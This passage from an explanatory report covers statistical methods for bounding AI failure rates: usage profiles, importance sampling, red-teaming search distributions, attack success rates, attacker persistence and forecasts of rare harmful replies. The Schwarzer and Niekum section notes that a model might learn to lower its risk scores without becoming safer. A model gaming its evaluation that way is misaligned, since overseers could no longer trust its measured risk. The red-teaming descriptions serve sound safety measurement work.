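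If the tests follow the operational profile, N tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure probability, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.) If they don't, the bound is

3 · (the largest value of w/n among the groups)

where w is a group's share of use and n the number of tests it received. Even with no failures in the tests, some groups may fail occasionally, as long as their failure rates multiplied by their numbers of tests add up to no more than about 3. In the worst case, all these possible failures belong to the group with the fewest tests relative to its share of use.

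In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests cover five groups, one of which has only six tests. If that group makes up 0.2% of use, as it does of the tests, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%. If it makes up 10.2% of use, their formula gives a bound of 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in that group, and 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.2% for the same case, about a twentieth of the correct value.

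Adding 300 tests on the neglected group, a 10% increase in the total, greatly reduces the bound on the failure rate for the changed profile, to 0.22%. With 300 more tests for each of the five groups, the original 0.1% bound holds even if any group's share is up to ten percentage points higher than expected.

If each group has n tests without a failure, the overall failure probability is at most about 3/n, however people divide their requests among the groups. For a bound of 0.1%, five groups would need about 15,000 tests in total, instead of the 3,000 needed if each group's share of requests were known. A model that passed all 1,320 GDPval tasks, 30 per occupation, would have a bound of about 10% for an arbitrary mix of occupations, compared with 0.2% if use were spread evenly.

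Language models rarely pass thousands of tests without a failure, so an assessor can instead calculate an upper limit for each group's failure rate and apply the least favourable mix, as in the example with tax questions. Both approaches assume that the tests within each group resemble what users ask.

A profile can also change after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring use and recalculating the risk. It estimates a group's failure rate as 1/(t + 2) after t tests without a failure, then multiplies this by the group's current share of use. If the share of the group with six tests grew from 0.2% to 10.2%, its risk would rise from 0.025% to 1.3%, and the company would know where to test next. The company could add tests until the total risk returned to its old level, or run a fixed number of extra tests and let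 the risk fall gradually.

### Whether a range is narrow enough to use

Whether a range from 0.33% to 0.95% is narrow enough to be useful depends on the limit the company has to meet. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes how aviation sets such limits. They apply to the average probability of a harmful event and are stricter for more serious events. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Losing the warning counts as minor, because pilots also look out for the signs themselves, and may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for the component that recognises the signs is based partly on the assumption that an aircraft passes two of them on an average flight, so the limit also depends on a guess about use.

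The assistant with the tax questions would meet a limit of 2.5% and exceed a limit of 0.2% whatever the mix of requests. Whether it meets a limit of 0.75% depends on the mix, and the company now knows to check how common tax questions are. Even if factual questions make up 40% of requests, the assistant meets the limit as long as tax questions make up less than 5.9%. If they are more common than that, the company could hand some of them to a human.

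Choosing between two models can be even easier. Suppose a rival fails on 0.05% of rewriting requests, 0.8% of factual questions and 4% of tax questions. Its overall failure rate is between 0.24% and 0.75%, a range that overlaps heavily with the first assistant's. The ranges alone don't show which model is better, but the rival fails less often in every group, so its overall failure rate is lower for any given mix of requests.

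*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that no single prior is the worst case for every question. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate can give an optimistic level of confidence that the rate is below some bound. Likewise, if factual questions cause most of the severe failures, the worst usage mix for severe failures may differ from the worst mix for failures overall.

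### Groups missing from the list or hidden in the average

Forgetting to list a group gives it a weight of zero. If the company had forgotten tax questions, its range would have been 0.28% to 0.46%. This is lower and much narrower than the correct range, so the omission would have made the result look more precise.

A usage log can put an upper bound on this error. The company can add a group for everything else and check how many logged conversations belong there. If a random sample of 300 contains none, the group's share is at most about 1%, at the 95% confidence level, so it can add no more than about one percentage point to the failure rate. Without a log, the company has no comparable way to bound the share of requests it hasn't thought of.

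A complete list doesn't protect people whose requests are rare. Suppose 2% of users write in a language in which the assistant fails 20% of the time, and it fails 0.6% of the time for everyone else. If everyone uses it equally often, the overall failure rate is 0.99%, which would satisfy Zhao's hypothetical operator despite the 20% rate for that group. If half of the group then stops using the assistant because of its failures, the overall rate falls to 0.80%.

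One option when usage frequencies are uncertain is to make separate claims about failure rates for separate conditions of use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) illustrates this with a safety monitor in an automated car, restricting a claim to dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second and with one software version. An assistant's operator could similarly limit the failure rate in each language as well as the average rate.

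This requires sufficiently detailed records. Salako and Muhammad examine logs that record a monitor's failures but not whether each was a missed danger or a false alarm. They find that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such logs can be dangerously optimistic. An operator whose log doesn't record the user's language can't even calculate a failure rate for each language.

Small groups also need many tests of their own, and methods that save tests by borrowing from other groups can hide a high failure rate in a small group. Suppose the assistant fails 5 of 10 tests in a rare language, while the shared prior expects 90% success. If that prior counts as much as 30 to 100 tests, the range in one of HIP-LLM's examples, the estimated failure rate for that language would be between 14% and 20%, although the observed rate is 50%. The full method learns from the data how similar the groups are,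 which could reduce this effect. But ten tests are weak evidence either way, so an assessor looking for badly served groups should publish the raw counts next to the estimates and test the suspicious groups further.

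## What a failure search shows without a usage distribution

A company can work with a rough range for the share of tax questions because it already knows that people ask them. It is worse off when a tester finds an odd prompt that makes the assistant give dangerous advice, and nobody knows whether one user in a thousand or one in ten million will ever write something similar. Failure searches produce many findings like this.

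### Three tasks in the testing of automated systems

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks in black-box testing, where testers supply inputs to a system, such as an automated car or aircraft collision-avoidance software, and watch the results. In the table, p(x) is the probability of input x in use, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise.

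| Task | What the tester looks for | What p does |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | Some x with F(x) = 1 | Nothing |
| Find the likeliest failure | The x with the highest p(x) among those with F(x) = 1 | Ranks the failures |
| Estimate the failure probability | The sum of p(x) · F(x) over all x | Weights every failure |

Only a search for any failure at all can be done without a usage distribution. The tester still needs to define failure and limit the permitted inputs, since no driver could avoid a simulated car that suddenly appears a metre ahead. Trying inputs at random is slow if failures are rare, so testers usually score each run by how close it came to failing. In driving tests, the score is often the smallest distance between the vehicles, and the search keeps changing the inputs to reduce it. For chat, a classifier that rates how offensive a reply is can provide a similar score.

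A search for the likeliest failure includes probability in its score. In adaptive stress testing, a simulated opponent disturbs the system step by step. It receives a higher reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, and a penalty if the run ends without a failure. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) says the method finds the likeliest failures "according to a prescribed probability model". If the tester prescribes a poor model of traffic, the search can return the wrong crash. For example, de Gelder and colleagues fitted two densities to the same cut-ins, and the likeliest crash could well be different under each.

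Even correctly identifying the most likely failure leaves the overall failure rate unknown. If one failing input occurs once in a million uses, and 1,000 others each occur once in ten million, the most likely failure accounts for only 1 of the 101 failures expected per million uses.

Estimating the failure probability is the hardest of the three tasks, and it makes the other two easy. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) explains that a tester who works out which inputs make a system fail, and how probable they are, also finds individual failures and can pick out the likeliest. Finding individual failures helps much less with estimating the failure probability. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), searches for individual failures tend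 to converge on a single one, such as the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

### Turning a search into a failure probability

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous inputs and still estimate the failure probability. The tester draws N inputs from a distribution q that favours failures, then corrects for the difference between q and p:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) · [F(x₁) · p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + F(x_N) · p(x_N)/q(x_N)]

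If q produces an input 50,000 times as often as users do, a failure on that input counts for only 1/50,000.

Suppose that a search leads testers to a region of inputs, say questions about combining two particular medicines, that makes up 2 in 100,000 uses. They draw 1,000 inputs from this region, in the proportions in which users send them, and the assistant fails on 400. Every input in the region is 50,000 times as common in the test as in use, so the region adds

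400/1,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.000008

or 8 failures per million uses, with a margin of about 0.6 either way. To reach the same precision by sampling at random from all use, the testers would need about 83 million demands.

The calculation depends on knowing that the region makes up 2 in 100,000 uses. If the true share were 1 in 1,000, the region would add 400 failures per million uses, and if it were 1 in 10 million, it would add 0.04. The assistant fails in 40% of uses within the region in every case, so we can't work out how often users encounter the failure from that rate alone, and another 1,000 tests in the region wouldn't help. Zhao therefore accepts evidence from failure searches in a reliability claim only if the assessor also corrects for the difference between the test and operational profiles.

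The estimate also covers only the region that the testers searched. Corso and colleagues state that the total is correct only if q can produce every failure-causing input that can occur in use. Suppose the assistant also fails on 5% of questions about inheritance tax, which make up 1 in 1,000 uses. That adds 50 failures per million uses, about six times as many as the medicine questions, and the 1,000 tests include none of them.

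Adding a handful of ordinary inputs does not solve this. If testers draw 990 inputs from the medicine region and 10 from ordinary use, each ordinary input represents about a tenth of all use. One failure among those ten would raise the estimate from 8 per million to about 10%. Corso and colleagues treat very large weights as a sign that q is a poor choice, and describe remedies such as limiting the weights or combining the estimate with one from plain random sampling. A company would probably do best to test several thousand ordinary inputs and search the rare regions separately.

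In theory, the ideal q samples only failing inputs, in the same relative proportions as they occur in use. Every test would then fail and carry the same weight, equal to the failure probability. But constructing this q requires already knowing that probability, so practical methods approximate q from the failures they find.

For language models, the formula is easier to apply to replies than to messages, because a model assigns a probability to every reply it could write, but no comparable calculation gives the probability that a user will send a particular message. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query safely thousands of times and harmfully once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which harmful replies appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Its method draws replies from a deliberately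 unsafe second model and weights them to match the model under test, using the two models' probabilities for each reply as p and q.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate without a second model how often rare failures happen. They interrupt the model as it writes and use more computation on unfinished replies that seem more likely to end badly. Methods like these can establish that a given query gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. A service that receives that query a million times a year will give about 100 harmful replies to it, while one that receives it ten times will probably give none.

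Some researchers do sample inputs, but from a distribution they choose themselves. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over inputs for language models in 2025. The paper estimates how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular token across random inputs. This probability is well defined, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes that choice when people use it.

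### The distributions inside automated red-teaming

An automated failure search draws its test inputs from some distribution, even if nobody designed that distribution to resemble use. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. It used the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to generate questions for a chatbot that also ran on Gopher, and a classifier to decide which replies were offensive. The prompt for generating the questions was the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Out of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) led to an offensive reply.

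The researchers then tried more aggressive methods. In one, the question-writing model saw earlier questions as examples, chosen with a strong preference for those that had drawn offensive replies. If the classifier gave the reply to one question a 90% chance of being offensive and the reply to another 10%, the first question was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen. Another method trained the model with rewards for offensive replies. Over 40% of the trained model's questions drew such replies, and 78% of all its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

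The chatbot and the classifier were the same throughout, so the rise from 3.7% to over 40% came entirely from the questions. Neither figure estimates how often users would get an offensive reply. People don't usually take their questions from a list of things to ask someone, and few people repeatedly ask a chatbot about invisibility. Perez and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that if no test question causes harm, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution they tested. They advise examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, because users may ask the questions in a small group more often than the question-writing model does.

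Many searches also require the test inputs to be fluent. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed questions because users might plausibly write them, unlike the meaningless strings of characters that some other methods produce. *ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models and rewards prompts that are likely as well as effective. It measures likelihood by how probable a language model finds the text, whereas stress tests for driving use a model of the disturbances on the road. A language model's probabilities are a poor substitute for data on what users send, because people write to chatbots more carelessly than they write most published text. Zhou and colleagues' real customers, for example, sent far more short messages than the simulated ones did. A polished question that nobody has asked may therefore count as more likely than a misspelt one that thousands of people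 send every day. Requiring fluency removes inputs that ordinary users would hardly ever send, but it doesn't show how often they send the rest.

Searches that converge on one kind of question are of limited use to developers, so many also reward variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) evaluates a set of test prompts by the percentage that get a toxic reply and by standard measures of text diversity. Such measures often count shared words, so they would treat "How do I lower my blood pressure?" and "What brings hypertension down?" as very different, although both ask for the same thing. Actual use is also concentrated, with three topics making up most ChatGPT messages. A varied set of prompts helps find more kinds of failure, but it may represent actual use less accurately than a repetitive set would.

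Driving researchers have a more formal version of this idea for cases where they have no probabilities. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how well the tests cover the space of possible inputs. One is the largest gap between tests, and another compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the total volume. For cut-ins with four parameters and ten values each, 10,000 tests cover every combination. For messages of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ combinations, most of them nonsense, and no agreed measure of the distance between two messages. Spreading tests evenly also means choosing a distribution, as in the test suite that gave short, medium and long gaps equal weight.

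Invented people, or personas, come closest to a population of users. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful test requests from a persona's point of view. Some personas were expert testers, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. When the program generates personas itself, GPT-4o rates how well each one suits the request, and the program keeps the higher-rated one. The method does not account for how common such people are in any population.

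On six target models, requests succeeded on average 15.3% of the time without personas, 25.7% with the most effective expert persona, and 13.3% with the yoga instructor. The last figure doesn't measure how often the models fail yoga instructors, because the original requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and yoga instructors presumably want help with other things. Deng and colleagues warn that personas are "far from capturing the full breadth" of people's expertise and experience, and can be stereotypical. They also invited 11 practitioners to write personas, and ten described themselves, which adds real people's perspectives, but only those of people who test AI systems for a living. To approximate use, a tester would have to select personas in proportion to the user population and find out what each kind of person asks for, which is the same information that the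 population methods lack.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual result of a failure search is an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this number as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. What it estimates depends on a threat model with three parts:

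- criteria that define a successful attack
- a distribution over the attackers' goals
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access

An attack success rate also depends on how testers combine several attempts at the same goal. Two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues find that published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions.

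Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two attack methods on a version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the testers collected 392 replies to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

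They then ran their own experiment on repeated attempts, using 100 harmful requests and 49 settings for how randomly the model picks its words. They collected 49 replies to each request at each setting. The share of replies that were harmful stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random.

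| | Requests 1–20 succeed | Requests 21–100 succeed | One reply | At least one of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less random setting | Always | Never | 20% | 20% |
| More random setting | 90% of the time | 2.5% of the time | 20% | 77% |

The two settings are equally risky if each person asks once, but the second is far riskier if people keep trying. A tester therefore has to decide whether the claim is about single or repeated attempts. Repetition may also explain much of an attack's apparent success. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 attack methods and simply repeated each request up to 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had achieved 88%, although with a different grader.

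The choice of goals matters just as much. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but they included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Answering such questions raises a model's attack success rate but does not make the model unsafe. Comparisons between categories have a similar problem because one category may contain harder requests than another.

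According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison between categories is reasonable if the goals come from harmful requests that people have sent to a deployed system. The goal distribution is then an operational profile restricted to harmful requests, and an attack success rate can contribute to a failure probability. If 0.5% of messages were harmful requests and the model complied with 4% of them, this would add 200 failures per million messages. If researchers made up the goals, there is no usage frequency by which to multiply the attack success rate.

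Errors by the grader can also create or hide differences. If α is the true success rate, then

measured rate = (share of real successes that the grader recognises) · α + (share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts) · (1 − α)

In one of their examples, attacks on two systems each succeed exactly half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the grader recognises 90% of successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, against 76% and 16% on the second. In a published test that they cite, a rule-based grader put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

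One advantage of a search over random sampling is that grading errors matter less. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies hardly affects a measured failure rate of 40%. In a random sample of use with 8 real failures per million replies, the same grader would produce about 125 false alarms for every real failure.

### People who look for failures on purpose

A usage log can predict future failures only if people's reasons for sending messages have little to do with where the system fails. Attackers break this condition because they look for failures. Suppose one of the prompts from the medicine region is useful to attackers, and somebody posts it online. If 1% of uses now copy it, and it still causes a failure 40% of the time, the region's failures rise from 8 to 4,000 per million uses, although the model hasn't changed. The region's earlier share of 2 in 100,000 uses was accurate,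 but it didn't limit how often attackers would use the region later.

Without a usage distribution, testers can instead make a claim about the worst case across every input within stated limits. Engineers can sometimes prove such claims by analysing a system's internal workings, but Corso and colleagues note that neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Without a proof, testers can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst failure they have found. For any chat model that accepts any message any number of times, the worst case is probably a serious failure, so comparing worst cases doesn't help anyone choose between such models. The worst case becomes informative when something outside the model sets the limits, as the permissions of Zhao's billing assistant do.

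A second option is to measure the effort an attack takes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance of success within K attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^K. With s = 1%, half of attackers would succeed within 69 attempts. A service that closes an account after 20 attempts would limit the chance to 18% per account. This measure shows whether a safeguard makes attacks harder, without a guess about how many people will attack.

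The effort needed to find an attack depends on the testers' skill, and a more skilled attacker may need much less. Once an attack is public, others can use it without that effort. Even if 392 independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 0.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

The third possibility is to put a distribution over attackers, including their goals and persistence. Suppose that 90% of attackers try 5 times, 9% try 100 times and 1% try 10,000 times, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1%. About 2.3% of attackers succeed, and the most persistent 1% account for 43% of the successes, so the estimate depends heavily on a very small group. Logs identify only the attackers the company has recognised, and samples such as OpenAI's leave out banned accounts. The distribution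 also changes in response to the system, because people may give up when a defence improves and return when a model gains a valuable capability.

The effort measure seems the most useful of the three for deciding whether safeguards are strong enough, as long as the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they have in mind. A distribution over attackers suits a company that wants to estimate how many incidents to prepare for next month, but it will need frequent updates and is least reliable for a new model.

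### What a search can still establish

Even without knowledge of frequencies, a single confirmed failure disproves a claim that a system never does something, but not a claim that it fails in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues count such findings as "existence proof" and exempt them from their criticism, since a search can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. The tester should still repeat the input to see how often the failure recurs, and have a person check the grader's verdict.

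A failure may also be harmless in most circumstances. Zhang and colleagues separate the condition that triggers a mistake from the situation in which the mistake does damage. Glare may briefly hide the car in front, but the tracking software will probably fill the gap. Even if it doesn't, the cars will collide only if they are close together. Similarly, an assistant that gets a dose wrong causes harm if the user acts on the answer without checking it. To estimate the harm, a company would have to know how often the mistake and the damaging situation occur together.

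A search also provides a direct test of a repair. If an input caused a failure 40% of the time and the repair had no effect, ten good replies in a row would occur only 0.6% of the time. But the repair may work only for that wording, so the developers should set aside some inputs from the same region and test the repaired model on those. If it passes all 300 of them, its failure rate in the region is at most about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That would reduce the medicine questions' contribution from 8 failures per million uses to at most about 0.2, but calculating this reduction requires knowing the region's share of uses.

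A failure search can also compare two systems if testers search both equally hard, with the same goals, number of attempts and access, and a grader that is about equally accurate on both. Reusing prompts that were collected because an earlier model failed on them makes the comparison unfair. The earlier model will look bad because of how the prompts were chosen, and a new model may look better only because nobody has yet searched for its own weaknesses.

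This may partly explain why OpenAI's difficult prompts did little better than guessing at predicting large changes in real failure rates, while Petri ranked models almost exactly as ordinary public chats did. OpenAI had collected its prompts from earlier models' misbehaviour, whereas Petri searches each model afresh. But the models in the Petri comparison were probably very different in quality, while OpenAI compared successive versions of one product, which are harder to tell apart.

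## Failures too rare to appear in a test sample

A company could miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations even if it drew its test conversations at random from exactly the mix its users will send and its grader never made a mistake. The test would probably be too small to contain such a failure.

### What a clean test proves

If each demand fails with probability p, the chance that n independent demands all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who has seen no failures can ask how high p could be before such a clean result became implausible. At the 95% confidence level, the upper bound is the value of p for which

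(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−np), so np is about ln 20, or 2.996, and p is about 3/n. This approximation is poor for very small samples. After ten tests without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact value is 26%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

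A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by finishing 275 million miles without a death, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Paddock says in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. With no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound more than 27 times the human rate.

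The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same during those years. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher quoted in Derek Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), considers the RAND conclusion right under that condition. A manufacturer that updates its software every few months would have to restart the count or argue that the update did not make the system less safe.

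Chat services can collect test cases much faster than car makers, but they have far more usage to cover. A million conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 3 failures per million, so a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 300 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the service would need 300 million conversations without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in a million tests | Failures per day at 100 million conversations |
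|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 1 |

Ten failures a day may not matter if they are rude replies, but they would if they are usable instructions for a weapon. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events almost impossible to observe in testing will happen with non-negligible frequency in public use. Replaying logged conversations can also miss such events. Williams and colleagues registered a threshold of about 0.003% of replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would allow about 3,000 cases in 100 million replies.

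### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that finds no failures discards information, because it counts a reply that could easily have been harmful the same as one that was almost certain to be harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain.

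The elicitation probability is the chance that a model's reply to a particular query shows an unwanted behaviour. It is often small but not zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

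The forecast has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of one specific bad reply from the model's own word probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises, and keep the ten highest scores.
3. For each of these ten, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high. Plot log S against the score and fit a straight line, log S = a · score + b.
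4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives a probability.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. In this example, the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer, and the forecast continues that pattern.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion | From the test |
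| 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million | From the test |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |

The test would almost certainly contain no bad reply. But the worst of 100,000 queries would get one about 1% of the time, and someone who sent that query 60 times would have about an even chance of getting a bad reply. The 1% forecast is sensitive to the slope. It would be 0.4% if the score rose by 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 2.5% if the score rose by 0.6.

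The same line also gives forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of n queries once. That chance can be high even if no single query is likely to get a bad reply. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply.

The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the test data. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs and lows, the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, so the stronger support for their choice is how well the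 lines fitted their data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous information on each of 19 subjects. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

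The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. An underestimate is the more dangerous error because a developer who relies on it could release a model that isn't ready.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of these misses may have had little practical importance, since the average difference between forecast and true probabilities was below 0.02. For example, a forecast of one in a trillion is 1,000 times too low if the true probability is one in a billion, even though both probabilities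 are tiny.

These results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

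The main experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 900. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a day's use of our hypothetical service would extrapolate by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, but they could not check this because generating and scoring billions of queries would cost too much.

### Whether the test resembles use

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. This held in their experiments because one model wrote all the queries on a subject from the same instructions, and the researchers divided them at random into test and "deployment" sets. The experiments therefore tested extrapolation to larger numbers of similar queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may use it in new settings.

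In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the worst of 2,050 others from the same random split. The forecast was about 60 times too low (1.8 orders of magnitude).

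The forecast can fail even without a shift between test and use. Schwarzer and Niekum identify two causes. The line may bend upwards beyond the test data, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that has the highest scores. They built an example of the second with a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, and its scores then did not reflect the attacks. The 891 prompts that stood for deployment usually contained at least one.

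They propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and warn that a model might learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer, for instance by misbehaving later in its reply.

*Estimating Tail Risks* improves a different part of the method. It estimates elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, so a developer no longer has to rely on one exact sentence. It then accurately predicts the worst case among unseen queries, but this was an easy test of extrapolation. The researchers reworded 309 requests 25 times each, then put 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in the test set and the rest in the deployment set. Nearly every request therefore appeared in both sets,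 and the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set.

### Rare outputs under an artificial distribution

Researchers can avoid the question of resemblance by defining the input distribution themselves. Before Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2024) did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used language models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token.

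"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares ways to estimate how often a model outputs a particular rare token. The tokens tested had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for plain random sampling to work. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for their rarity, gave the best estimates. Extrapolation from the model's internal values came second, and both beat plain sampling.

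The better of the two extrapolation methods records the model's internal state on many inputs and splits each state into two parts. It combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need to find any input that triggers the behaviour, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently.

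*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that this assumption tends to make the estimates too high, whereas importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search finds nothing. The paper proposes a third method that usually scores best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation method can score better because it tends to overestimate. The paper also notes that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust their estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do for a real product.

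In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to whole replies from commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They use a separate open model to turn random numbers into prompts, so the distribution is explicit and anyone can reproduce it. To reach rare cases, they run a first batch of prompts, keep those that draw the most severe replies, generate variations of them, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth in each of two rounds and 30% of the final batch crosses the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

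As few as 200 prompts were enough to estimate how often a model writes excessively long replies, but the estimates varied substantially depending on which open model generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are reference measures for comparing models and don't estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment.

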